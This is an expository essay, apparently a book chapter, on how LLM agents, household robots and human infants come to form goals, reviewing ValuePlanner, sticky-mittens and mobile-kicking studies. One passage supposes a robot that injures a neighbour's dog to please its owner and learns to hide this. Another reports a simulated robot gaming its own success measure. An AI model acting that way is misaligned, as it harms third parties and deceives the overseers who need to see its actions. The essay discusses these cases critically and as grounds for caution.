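Large language models remove most of this limit on vocabulary because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. An early example was Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its program sent the language model GPT-4 a description of what the agent was carrying and what it had achieved so far, with a request for a suitable next task. Voyager's designers also gave the agent a value for novelty by stating in the instructions, in plain English, that its overall aim was to discover as many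 diverse things as possible.

A more recent agent, ValuePlanner, has seven such values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, tested it in a simulated home with 94 objects. Nobody gives the agent any tasks. It has a fixed list of weights for these values:

- physical security, such as being fed and rested
- security of the surroundings
- pleasure
- stimulation
- achievement
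- stewardship, meaning care for the home and the things in it
- enrichment, meaning doing ordinary things with care, such as tidying a room before relaxing in it

Zhang and colleagues adapted the list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic human values. They left out power, tradition and universalism because the agent lives alone. They also merged kindness and rule-following into stewardship, split security in two, and added enrichment.

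The total value of a sequence of actions $\tau$ is

$$\Delta V(\tau)=\sum_{t}\mathbf{w}^{T}\,\Delta\mathbf{V}_t$$

where $\Delta\mathbf{V}_t$ lists how much each step adds to each of the seven values, and $\mathbf{w}$ lists the weights. As an invented example, suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 4 to stewardship and playing a game adds 5 to pleasure. An agent with weights of 0.9 for stewardship and 0.2 for pleasure rates cleaning at 3.6 and the game at 1.0, so it cleans. With the weights reversed, the ratings are 0.8 and 4.5, so it plays.

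A language model proposes a list of subgoals, such as having a cup filled with water, and the same model in the role of critic looks for a list that would score higher. After up to four rounds, a conventional planning program works out the individual actions. The language model revises any subgoal that the planner finds no way to reach, and reconsiders the remaining list after each success. Repeated actions count for less and less, to stop the agent from cleaning the same table over and over.

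Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other agents that had the same descriptions of the values. ValuePlanner averaged 17.1 points of value, and the best of the others averaged 11.9. It also used about 16 kinds of action, compared with 7 to 11 for the others. Another language model awarded the points, so ValuePlanner may have scored well because the two were similar. However, when people compared pairs of action sequences, their judgments agreed well with the model's. People could also guess the order of ValuePlanner's values better than chance from its behaviour alone. But its behaviour matched its assigned values no more closely than the simplest competitor's did, so it scored higher because it got more done.

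ValuePlanner's seven weights play much the same role as Darwin III's values for seeing and reaching. In both cases, a designer chose which results count as good and left open how to achieve them. But a value scheme changes an agent's connections, whereas these weights only guide its planning, so ValuePlanner learns nothing lasting from its successes.

The agent's goals also clearly derive from its values. When Zhang and colleagues gradually moved the weight from pleasure to stewardship in one experiment, the agent's achievements shifted accordingly. An agent with no weight on stewardship would clean only if cleaning served one of its other values. Since the agent cannot form habits, it could not have kept pursuing a goal after the weight supporting it was removed.

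### Are these goals new, or only borrowed from people?

Nobody listed the activities that ValuePlanner chose, so a particular plan could surprise its designers. But cleaning kitchens and reading books are standard activities in human writing about homes, and they presumably appeared thousands of times in the language model's training text.

Goals that come from human writing can still be the agent's own. Children also get many of their goals from other people, and a girl who takes up chess because her grandfather plays still has that goal herself. For the weak form of the question about built-in values, it is enough that the designers neither named nor foresaw the goal. But its origin in human writing makes it harder to say what the designers built in. While Edelman's group could list everything that went into Darwin III, nobody can list everything a language model has learned about what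 people want.

The goals may not even match human ones closely. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Yi-Long Lu and three colleagues compared tasks that people and a language model came up with. The model's tasks were less social and less physical than people's, even when the researchers told it about a person's values. Text is an unrepresentative sample of human life, since people seldom write about small physical acts such as scratching an ankle or moving a chair.

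One way to test whether an agent can form new goals is to put it in a world with an unfamiliar rule, such as plants that grow only when someone sings to them, and see whether it develops goals that make sense only there. This would be more informative than looking for proposals that no human has ever written, because nobody can search everything a model learned from, and a random string of words would count as new. IMAGINE faced a modest version of the unfamiliar-rule test, with plants that needed water. ValuePlanner would do badly on it, because its goals have to use a fixed list of possible conditions and it cannot learn new uses for things. Zhang and colleagues give the example of discovering that a bowl can serve as a lid.

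### When nobody wants the robot's goals

Rutkowska complained that a robot's goals come too directly from its designer. People who want to use robots at home have the opposite worry. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that a robot driven by novelty or learning progress will fixate on anything that surprises it, most of which is no use to its owner. It might also search someone's bag, break fragile objects to see what happens, or enter a room where it isn't allowed.

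Laboratory tests tend to hide the risk that a robot choosing its own goals won't learn what its owner wants. Researchers commonly let a robot explore freely and then measure its average success on tasks drawn from everything that can be done in its environment. If the environment is a table with three objects, the robot will probably have practised something close to any task the researchers choose. A real house offers far more to learn than a robot has time for, and the owner cares about only a small part of it.

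Their solution is to give the robot a purpose, their term for what a designer or user wants from it. The robot needs its own internal version of this purpose, called a desire, which has to be general enough to apply in different places. For example, the desire to have fruit sorted into containers might lead to the goal of putting bananas in a basket in one kitchen and pears in a bag in another. Designers can build in some desires, such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting people, and can give safety absolute priority. The robot acquires other desires from its users.

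Baldassarre and colleagues name several unsolved problems, including how to ensure that the robot's desire matches what the user meant. They also concede that learning a desire from a user requires a built-in criterion to guide it, for instance one that leads the robot to interact with people and find out what they want. In this framework, the robot can invent its own desires only as a means to other desires, so they are derived goals by design, and a new final value would be a malfunction.

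*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes a robot that still invents its own tasks but concentrates on objects relevant to its user's purpose. The paper reports the first results in which this approach had advantages over undirected exploration. More abstract wishes are harder to incorporate. According to *From Language to Drives* (2026), it remains largely unresolved how to bring what people say they want into the motives of a robot that sets its own goals without disrupting its development.

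### The cake and the barking dog

A robot can also go wrong while trying to please its owner. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook discuss household robots that form goals by predicting which states would be valuable, including states they have never experienced. A robot that has run out of chores might predict that its owner would be happy if there were a cake, and bake one. It might also notice that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner and decide to silence the dog, perhaps by injuring it.

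Rolf and Crook distinguish three ways a goal can be new. It can be physically new, because the object or state did not exist before. It can be new to an observer, who needs a new explanation for what the robot is doing. Or it can be new inside the agent, which has formed a new representation to steer its behaviour or started using an old one that way. Planning programs form new internal goals whenever they break a task into steps, but those steps stay within a task that somebody designed. The CoinRun agent's run to the end of the level was new to its observers, but it is much less clear whether the agent represented it as a goal.

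The cake is a derived goal that the robot forms by prediction. It needn't have baked a cake before, as long as it can predict from experience that one would make its owner happy. Prediction makes such a robot more inventive but also dangerous, because its predictions are least reliable in situations it has never met. Rolf and Crook give the example of a robot sent to withdraw cash from a machine. At home it is allowed to pick up anything its owner wants, so it might not recognize that taking money in the street is theft.

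Rolf and Crook doubt that a list of rules could solve this, since a designer who could foresee every situation that might need a rule could have listed the robot's goals instead. They suggest that the robot's values should include social acceptance, empathy and obedience, shaped by the people around it. A robot that expected disapproval for hurting the dog would be less likely to do it. They accept that such a robot would also acquire human weaknesses. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and a robot that valued obedience might do the same.

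A value for acceptance has another difficulty. In Rohde and Di Paolo's experiment, a simulated robot found a way to score highly on its own estimate of success without approaching the light. A robot that values its owner's approval might likewise learn that an injured dog causes no disapproval if the owner never finds out. Rolf and Crook don't argue that anyone should build such robots, and their examples are a good reason for caution.

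### Motives without rewards

Every agent in this section attaches some kind of reward or value to its goals. The philosopher Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, argued that this isn't necessary. An animal or robot could have mechanisms that create motives under certain conditions. These would work like reflexes, but produce a goal instead of a movement. The agent need not expect or get any pleasure or reward from achieving the goal.

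Singh and colleagues found an inborn reward for opening boxes, which helps to show the difference. Evolution could instead have supplied a rule that created a motive to open a box whenever the agent saw a closed one. The agent would look for a way to open it and try again if it failed, but no signal would mark open boxes as good. The rule could spread because ancestors who had it found more food, even if none of their descendants knew this.

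Such an agent could still act sensibly. ValuePlanner's planning program finds a sequence of actions from a description of the desired state alone, without access to the seven values. The agent would also need to choose between competing motives, but could do so without adding up rewards. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) outlines a robot nursemaid with several independent motives and no single goal above them all.

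If Sloman is right, Rolf and Asada concluded too quickly that only reward can tell an agent what to treat as a goal. They could reply that an observer can always describe the box-opening agent as if it got a reward of 1 for every open box. But a goal was found in the reward $2ca$ by the same reasoning, and a description that fits the behaviour isn't evidence of a reward inside the agent.

It is less clear that Sloman escapes the regress to built-in criteria. A rule such as "if there is a closed box, want it open" specifies the desired state even more directly than a value scheme does. Rutkowska could rightly call this rule a built-in goal, even though it involves no reward.

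A more general rule would do better. Suppose a robot formed the motive to repeat any effect it had just seen another agent produce. The rule isn't specific to doors, bells or spinning coins, so what the robot came to want would depend on what it saw other agents do. The robot would still need a built-in mechanism, but so does any agent that wants anything. A fair objection would have to be that the mechanism specifies too much of what the robot comes to want, and this one specifies very little.

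The removal test in its usual form can't show whether such a motive has become a new final value, because there was never a reward to remove. The tester would instead have to take away the other agent, leave the robot able to learn, and see whether it kept spinning coins. If it stopped, the motive was only a response to what it had just seen. If it kept going even when that meant giving up other things it could have done, it would have come to seek something that no built-in criterion specified and no reward supported.

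IMAGINE has half of what an agent needs to acquire a new final value. Its word-swapping rule creates the goal of growing a plant without any reward for plants, and a pseudo-reward appears only when it tries to reach that goal. But it picks its goals at random from a long list, so it favors growing plants no more than any other goal it can describe. It would also need a process that made a few goals persist and displace the others, such as the self-sustaining habits that Di Paolo proposed.

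## How infants come to reach, explore and walk

Unlike IMAGINE, infants return to the same few goals for weeks. They reach for whatever is near, kick to make a toy move, and set off across the room again after falling. Psychologists have to infer an infant's values from behaviour like this. There are four kinds of explanation, and they lead to different predictions.

| What drives the infant | What we should see |
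|---|---|
| A built-in value for touching or seeing things | Infants repeat whatever brings contact or something to look at, and gradually stop when it no longer does |
| A general value for learning | Infants turn to whatever they are getting better at, and lose interest once they have mastered it |
| Coordination that settles without any value signal | The movement depends on the body and its surroundings, and changes when they do |
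| Goals taken from carers | Infants want what the people around them demonstrate, praise or make possible |

An infant could have all four at once, so the most useful experiments are those in which two of the predictions disagree.

### What newborns do with their arms

In 1982 the Swedish psychologist Claes von Hofsten filmed babies between five and nine days old as a brightly coloured object moved slowly in front of them. The babies' aim was poor, but their arms came closer to the object when they looked at it than when they looked elsewhere or had their eyes closed. Researchers had disagreed for years about whether newborns reach at all. In *Action in development*, von Hofsten (2007) counts such movements as flexible, goal-directed actions rather than primitive reflexes.

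Between about four and ten weeks, infants make fewer of these movements, often with a clenched fist, and spend longer just looking at the object. If contact were valuable from birth and nothing else changed, one would expect the movements to increase steadily.

Audrey van der Meer, Ruud van der Weel and David Lee (1995), in *The functional significance of arm movements in neonates*, tested whether newborns would work to see their own hands. They laid babies on their backs, with their heads turned to one side, and used small weights to pull their wrists towards their feet. Van der Meer recalls in *Babies are born to learn*, an AlphaGalileo science-news article, that the babies resisted the weights to keep the visible hand in view, while the hidden hand sank further as the researchers added weight.

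In another condition, the babies could see only the arm they were facing away from, on a video monitor, and they held that arm up. This counts against a reflex as the explanation, because turning a newborn's head to one side tends to straighten the arm on that side.

Van der Meer later put newborns in the dark with a narrow beam of light passing in front of them, so they could see a hand only when it was in the beam. According to von Hofsten, the babies controlled the position, speed and slowing of their arms to keep them in the light. Slowing down in time takes some anticipation. In *Prospective organization of neonatal arm movements*, Delafield‐Butt, Freer and colleagues (2018) looked for this kind of anticipatory control in 480 arm movements by full-term newborns, and they report that premature birth disrupts it.

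Holding an arm up against a weight meets the weak standard for a goal, since the babies corrected a disturbance. Edelman's value "seeing is better than not seeing" explains the experiment in the dark, where the hand was the only thing to see. It explains the experiment with weights less well, because those babies could have looked at the rest of the room without holding up an arm. They may value seeing things that move when they do, and a hand is probably the first such thing a baby sees.

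Newborns may also have learned some of this through practice before birth. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) cites evidence that fetuses at 22 weeks of gestation already move a hand differently depending on where it will end up.

### Four infants and their first reaches

Infants do not regularly reach the toy until months later. In *The transition to reaching*, Thelen, Corbetta and colleagues (1993) observed four infants every week in a standard reaching task. The infants first reached with an extended arm at ages ranging from 12 to 22 weeks. Two made large, vigorous movements and had to damp them down, while the two quieter infants had to put more energy into lifting their arms.

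Four infants are too few to show how common each route is, but they make a single inherited program for reaching seem unlikely. Thelen and colleagues conclude that the infant nervous system contains no detailed instructions for the path of the hand or the pattern of muscle activity. Each infant worked out a solution for its own arms. Darwin III's designers had made a similar claim about a value that marks the result without specifying how to achieve it.

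Thelen and colleagues say less about why the infants wanted the toy. In their account, reaching emerges when infants can intentionally adjust the force and stiffness of the arm, so they take the intention as given. A value for contact or a wish for a parent's approval could have kept all four infants trying.

Von Hofsten points out that before infants master reaching, they spend hours trying to get a hand to an object, and they mostly fail. A value that responded only to contact would rarely reward these attempts, while one that rose as the hand approached the object, as Darwin III's did, would reward many of them. But von Hofsten prefers the explanation that infants have a motive to find out what their own bodies can do.

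### Mittens that pick up toys

If contact with objects trains reaching, infants who get more of it early should reach sooner. Amy Needham and colleagues tested this in 2002 with infants of three to four months. The infants wore Velcro mittens, and the toys had matching Velcro, so a toy stuck to any hand that swatted it. Parents played with their infants this way for ten minutes a day over two weeks. Afterwards, the trained infants made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five in an untrained group.

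Klaus Libertus and Needham later compared the mittens with other kinds of training. Van den Berg and Gredebäck bring the results together in their review:

| Two weeks of training | Time spent reaching and grasping, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 12% | 30% |
| A parent moves the toy and touches it to the infant's hand | 5% | 12% |
| A parent encourages reaching but doesn't help | 11% | 16% |
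| A toy attached to the wrist, with no encouragement | 8% | 13% |
| None | Not measured | 15% |

The mittens seem less effective when one compares the groups' starting points. Van den Berg and Gredebäck point out that, before training, the mittens group was already reaching about twice as much as the group whose parents moved the toy. Relative to their starting points, the two groups improved almost equally, by factors of 2.5 and 2.4. The second group also finished slightly below infants who had received no training.

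Other teams got mixed results. One found no advantage immediately after the training but a difference in grasping two months later. By then, the mittens group had gone from grasping 4% of the time to 32%, and the comparison group from 2% to 18%. In another study, ordinary mittens led to more reaching than sticky ones.

Libertus then joined van den Berg's group for a larger test, reported in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg et al., 2022). They randomly divided 96 Swedish three-month-olds into three groups of 32 and registered their main analyses before collecting any data. They taped motion sensors to each infant's thumb and index finger and offered a toy eight times, before and after the two weeks. They counted only the first reach of each trial.

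| Group | Reaches before | Reaches after |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 83 | 124 |
| A parent moves the toy | 74 | 114 |
| No training | 84 | 133 |

Reaching rose by half or a little more in every group, and it rose most in the group that did no training. The mittens also made no difference to how smoothly the infants reached or how they opened their hands. Parents logged about 90 minutes of training on average, less than the 140 that ten minutes a day would have come to. But leaving out infants with less than an hour of training didn't change the result.

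So the evidence that early contact makes infants reach sooner is weak. That is only a weak argument against a built-in value for contact, because three-month-olds touch things all day, and a few minutes with mittens may add little to that. The mittens also keep infants from feeling the toy against their skin, which is an important part of ordinary contact.

The effect of sticky mittens on how infants see other people is better established. In one study, three-month-olds played with the mittens for 200 seconds and then repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. When the toys swapped places, these infants looked longer if the hand reached for the other toy than if it reached for the same toy in its new place. Infants without the training showed no such difference. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies with effects of this kind. Getting hold of a toy seems to help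 an infant notice what someone else is trying to get, which it would need to do before it could adopt that person's goal.

### Toys that move only when touched

*Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* (Williams and Corbetta, 2016) drew explicitly on Edelman's theory of innate values. For 11 infants, a toy moved and made sounds only when they touched it, while for another 11 it did so all the time. These 22 infants were just under three months old at the start and had a session every day for 14 days. A control group of 13 infants from an earlier study came in only for the first and last tests.

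The infants whose toy responded to touch made the most progress. They touched it more often, and they were looking at it during an increasing share of those touches. The infants whose toy was always moving touched it no more often than the controls did, although they moved their arms faster, presumably because they were trying to reach it.

Although the groups were small, this is good evidence that the consequences of a movement matter and that an exciting toy alone is not enough. If coordination settled regardless of its results, there would be no obvious reason for one group to do better. But the experiment doesn't show which consequence the infants valued. They might have enjoyed controlling the toy, or they might equally have enjoyed its sight and sound, which the second group got without having to move.

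A toy that moves all the time and stops for a few seconds when touched would separate these possibilities. Infants should touch it less and less if they value watching it move, but keep touching it if they value having an effect.

### Kicking to move a mobile

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have laid infants under a mobile and tied a ribbon from it to one foot, so that kicking makes the mobile move. Within minutes, many infants kick more. The traditional explanation is that the moving mobile is a reward, which makes this a simple case of a value for sight.

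Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, dispute that explanation. They recorded the feet of 16 infants, aged three to four months, and the mobile 100 times a second through four phases:

1. The mobile hung still while the infant moved freely.
2. An experimenter made the mobile turn, regardless of what the infant did.
3. A ribbon linked one foot to a sensor, and harder kicks turned the mobile faster.
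4. The experimenter detached the ribbon, and the mobile hung still again.

The infants' foot movement fell by 34% when the experimenter turned the mobile, and stayed low through the first minute with the ribbon. It then rose from 6.4 metres a minute to 10.1 in each infant's most active minute, and averaged 10.3 after the ribbon came off. Sloan and colleagues argue that if the infants had been kicking for a reward, they should have kicked more from the start and less once the mobile stopped. They think the infants had discovered that they were making the mobile move and were trying to get that connection back.

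Neither point is decisive. An animal needn't become more active while it is receiving a reward. A rat, for example, stops pressing its lever to eat the pellet. Behaviour that has earned a reward normally continues for a while after the reward stops, and the last phase, which lasted 96 seconds on average, was far too short to test the effect of removing the reward.

Some of the apparent persistence could also come from the mobile no longer distracting the infants. Their movement had dropped by 34% to about 6.1 metres a minute, which implies a starting level of roughly 9 if the figures use the same measure. In that case, they moved only slightly more after the ribbon came off than they had at the start. Sloan and colleagues also had no group that spent the same time under the mobile without ever controlling it, so restlessness may have contributed.

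Their records of individual infants are more persuasive. They looked for the moment when each infant's kicking increased fastest. Among the infants whose activity rose enough to count as learning, this moment came early for some, midway for others and late for the rest. The early increases were the largest. Infant 104, a boy, nearly doubled his kicking rate at about 95 seconds. Another infant, who would also have passed the usual test for learning, was still speeding up gradually at six minutes. A value signal that strengthens kicks a little at a time would more naturally produce a gradual increase, although a large enough signal could produce a sudden one.

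The infants may have learned as much from pausing as from kicking. With the ribbon attached, they typically moved for about three seconds and then stopped for two or three. An infant who never stopped couldn't tell whether the mobile would have turned anyway. The pauses needn't have been deliberate tests, since the infants also froze when the experimenter turned the mobile. A built-in tendency to stop and look at sudden movement would let them compare what the mobile did when they moved and when they were still, without intending to.

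Scott Kelso, who co-authored the study, favours an explanation based on coordination. In the second phase, the movements of the foot and the mobile were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. With the ribbon on, the correlation rose to 0.73, higher than the 0.52 between the infant's two feet. *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology* describes a model in which the infant and the mobile are two oscillators that influence each other, and a sense of agency arises from their interaction. *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* (Fujihira and Taga, 2023) also models how spontaneous movement could turn into goal-directed action in this task.

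The correlation is high partly because the ribbon makes the mobile follow the foot, and it doesn't explain why an infant should kick harder. If seeing the mobile turn directly excited the legs, the infants would have kicked more when the experimenter turned it, but they kicked less. A model of coordination therefore needs a further assumption about why infants strengthen the link once they have it, and a preference for having an effect would be enough. Kicking would then be a new skill that serves a very general built-in value, though it would serve a narrower one if the infants only liked to watch the mobile.

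### Scooting, crawling and walking to nowhere in particular

Grasping and moving around have all the features that followers of Chomsky take as signs of inborn structure. Rutkowska lists these features: children everywhere acquire the abilities quickly and without lessons, and very different experiences lead to much the same result. Her examples of variation make it implausible that each behaviour has its own built-in value, although that would explain these features neatly.

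She cites Wayne Dennis's 1960 report on children in Iranian orphanages who scooted in a sitting position instead of crawling. Dennis suspected that the staff's habit of leaving babies on their backs contributed to this. An inborn value for crawling would not have helped these children, and it would be odd for evolution to supply one for scooting. The children mentioned earlier who grasp with their feet pose the same problem for an inborn value that specifies the hand.

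Infants can even rely on different senses when moving around. Psychologists test infants' response to depth with the visual cliff, a table whose glass top extends over a visible drop. Rutkowska points to evidence that an infant's decision to cross can depend on feeling the surface instead of seeing the depth below. If built-in values are involved, they must apply to results that crawling and scooting share, such as getting to the other side.

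Studies by Karen Adolph's group in New York suggest that infants often walk without trying to reach a particular place. In *Bouts of Steps* (2016), Whitney Cole, Scott Robinson and Adolph watched 30 infants of 13 months and 30 of 19 months walk around a playroom. Half of the younger infants' bouts of walking were three steps or fewer, as were 41% of the older infants'. Most bouts ended in the middle of the floor.

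In *Where Infants Go* (2020), Justine Hoch, Jaya Rachwani and Adolph found that crawlers headed for destinations more often than walkers of the same age, but that only about half of the crawlers' bouts of crawling ended at one. Cameras on the infants' heads showed that when they did go to something, they had usually looked at it before setting off and took a short, straight path. Infants therefore often walk without a goal even though they are able to walk to one.

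*Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* qualifies this account by showing that infants directed their behaviour at targets more often as they learned to get around. Infants can also come across a target on the way, so one who sets off with no destination may still end up playing with a toy.

*It's the journey, not the destination* (Hoch, Sinclaire O'Grady and Adolph, 2019) reports another of the group's experiments, which comes close to a removal test. The researchers put some 15-month-olds in a room full of toys and others in a room with none. Both groups walked the same amount, so reaching toys cannot be the only reason infants walk. Toys did affect where they went, since the infants without toys stayed nearer to their carers and kept going over the same ground.

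Von Hofsten observes that infants stubbornly try to walk at an age when they could get about much more efficiently by crawling, and infers that expanding one's abilities is "extremely rewarding in itself." Data in *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph et al., 2012) weaken this example. Infants of 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. New walkers covered more ground than experienced crawlers, moved faster, and fell about as often. Walking may therefore have an advantage over crawling almost from the start, though this doesn't explain the weeks of wobbling before the first steps.

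A liking for aimless walking could also be useful, though perhaps only later, like the reward for opening empty boxes that Singh and colleagues found. In *Variety Wins*, Ori Ossmy, Hoch, Adolph and colleagues (2018) trained one team of simulated football-playing robots on walking paths recorded from infants at play, and other teams on straight lines, circles or squares. The team trained on infants' paths consistently beat the others over 1,000 simulated matches.

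None of this shows that walking for its own sake is a new final value. Walking passes the removal test for toys, since infants still walk when there are none, but it would also pass if infants were born enjoying movement.

### Attention to what can be learned

A value for learning should show up in what infants choose to look at, long before they can walk. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed sequences of events to infants of seven and eight months and recorded when they looked away. An ideal learner, a statistical model that had seen the same events so far, supplied the probability $p$ of each new one. Its complexity was

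$$-\log p$$

With base-2 logarithms, an event to which the model assigns a probability of 1/2 has a complexity of 1, and an event with a probability of 1/16 has a complexity of 4. The infants were most likely to look away when the complexity was very low or very high.

The finding rules out a simple preference for surprise, because infants with that preference would have paid most attention to the most improbable events. It doesn't yet favour learning progress over a fixed liking for medium complexity. The two explanations differ because progress depends on what the infant has already learned. An infant can make progress on a difficult sequence at first and none later, even though the events are still just as improbable.

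Francesco Poli and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, calculated the two separately for eight-month-olds who watched a picture appear in different places on a screen. The infants tended to stay with a sequence while they could still learn from it and to look away as progress slowed, much as the robot dog moved on once it could predict the effects of biting. However, the researchers calculated this progress from a model and assumed that the infants learned in a similar way.

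*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) argues for such a measure on practical grounds. It accepts that infants prefer novel, surprising and moderately complex things, but argues that these preferences alone wouldn't make them efficient learners. A preference for surprise, for example, would recreate the noisy-TV problem, with infants watching the pattern of raindrops instead of static. The link between curiosity and cognitive capacity is a correlation, so it can't show that curiosity makes children cleverer.

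Looking also takes very little effort, so an infant who watches a sequence for a few more seconds has not shown that it would struggle for weeks to reach or walk for the sake of learning. The 19-month-olds who were still taking two steps and stopping are particularly hard to explain by learning progress. If they were walking only to get better at it, one would expect a clearer decline as they improved. They may have been learning about the room instead, but infants walked just as much in the empty room, where there was little to learn about.

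### What infants take from their carers

Carers affect what infants can practise and whether they are praised for it. Van den Berg and colleagues note that cultures differ in the age at which children sit well, and that these differences result from daily activities over many months. In one experiment that van den Berg and Gredebäck describe, two-month-olds whose mothers praised their first attempts at reaching later reached more. Encouragement alone had little effect on the infants in the mittens studies, so praise probably strengthens reaching without causing it.

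Older infants adopt particular goals from adults. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király let 14-month-olds watch a woman switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the others used their hands. Psychologists still argue about the reason for this difference, but it is hard to imagine any of these infants trying to press a lamp with their foreheads if nobody had shown them.

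Children can have a goal well before they have the skill to achieve it. Von Hofsten and a colleague gave children blocks to fit into holes. Those aged 18 months and younger understood the task and tried very hard, but mostly laid a long block flat across the hole and pushed. At 22 months, children stood the block up first, and at 26 months they turned it to match the hole while moving it there. The youngest children can't have acquired the goal through past success at this task, as a value scheme would require. They presumably got it from an adult or from earlier experience of putting simpler objects into things.

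Infants also ask about objects by pointing at them. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) showed 16-month-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects and waited for them to point at one. An experimenter then demonstrated a use for either that object or the other one. Ten minutes later, the infants were more likely to copy the demonstration if it had involved the object they had chosen, although they had watched both kinds of demonstration equally closely. Even when a goal comes from an adult, then, the infant's own interest affects whether the infant later pursues it.

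This kind of learning needs its own starting point. Von Hofsten thinks infants have a social motive from birth, which shows in their attraction to faces and voices. Without something like it, a newborn would have no more reason to care about its mother's face than about the curtain behind her. Evolution could not easily have made the mother's face itself valuable in advance.

### How genes can value what an infant has yet to recognise

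In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that genes probably specify only simple reward circuits and that more complicated values grow out of learning. Genes can connect a taste receptor to a reward circuit because both develop in predictable places, but they can't easily do the same for a concept such as a friend or a promise. A child learns these concepts, and the neurons that represent them differ from one brain to the next.

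Edelman had cited the same variation in wiring as a reason not to program movements, and Turner applies the point to values. On this argument, genes can specify a value for contact fairly easily, since skin and its nerves are there from the start. A value for the sight of one's own hand near an object is much harder to specify, and Darwin III had one only because its designers built a separate network that recognised the hand.

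Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, describes a way around the problem in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a large part that learns nearly everything from scratch and a smaller part, including the brainstem, that has inborn reactions and its own crude detectors. Suppose one of these detectors responds to anything small and dark that scuttles, and makes the child flinch. Each flinch trains the learning part to predict flinches from what tends to come just before them. In time, a motionless spider or the word "spider" can cause alarm, although the genes specified only a reaction to small, dark, scuttling things.

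Newborns' interest in faces could start in the same way. Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed in 1991 that newborns have a crude template for a face, little more than dark patches where the eyes and mouth should be. The template is too crude to distinguish a mother from a stranger, but it only has to keep the infant looking at faces long enough to learn the difference.

*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, 2012) describes a working model that learns to recognize hands from ordinary video without labels. Hands are hard to learn about from pictures alone because they are small, change shape constantly and take up little of most scenes. The model has one built-in cue, called a "mover" event, in which something moves into contact with a still region and that region then moves or changes, as when a hand picks up a cup.

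Whenever this happens, the model stores an image of whatever did the moving. Suppose, for illustration, that hands appear in 2% of the patches in a video but are involved in 90% of mover events. Then 1,000 random patches will contain about 20 hands, while 1,000 stored images will contain about 900. The model can learn what most of the stored images have in common, and an occasional image of a ball that knocked over a skittle will do little harm.

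After that, the model can recognise a hand that isn't moving anything. It also learns where hands usually are relative to the face and the rest of the body, which lets it find hands in unfamiliar positions and add those to its collection. People generally look at what they are picking up, so the model can also use mover events to learn how the appearance of a nearby person's head indicates the direction of their gaze. Ullman and colleagues report that other cues worked less well than mover events.

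Von Hofsten thinks infants are born with more than this, including an ability to perceive that other people's actions have goals. The model suggests that some of that knowledge could come from a cue that contains no description of a hand, an eye or a person, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way. A fair test would have to check whether infants learn to recognise an unfamiliar object more quickly when they have seen it move other things.

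The model recognises hands but has no preferences, so it does not value them. A designer could add preferences by letting each mover event trigger a small value signal. The sight of a hand regularly comes just before such an event, so it would acquire value, as stripes did for Darwin VII. An infant built this way would start to watch other people's hands, and would have a reason to move its own towards a toy that it could knock or lift. Reaching would be a derived goal, and the inborn value behind it would apply equally to moving the toy with a foot.
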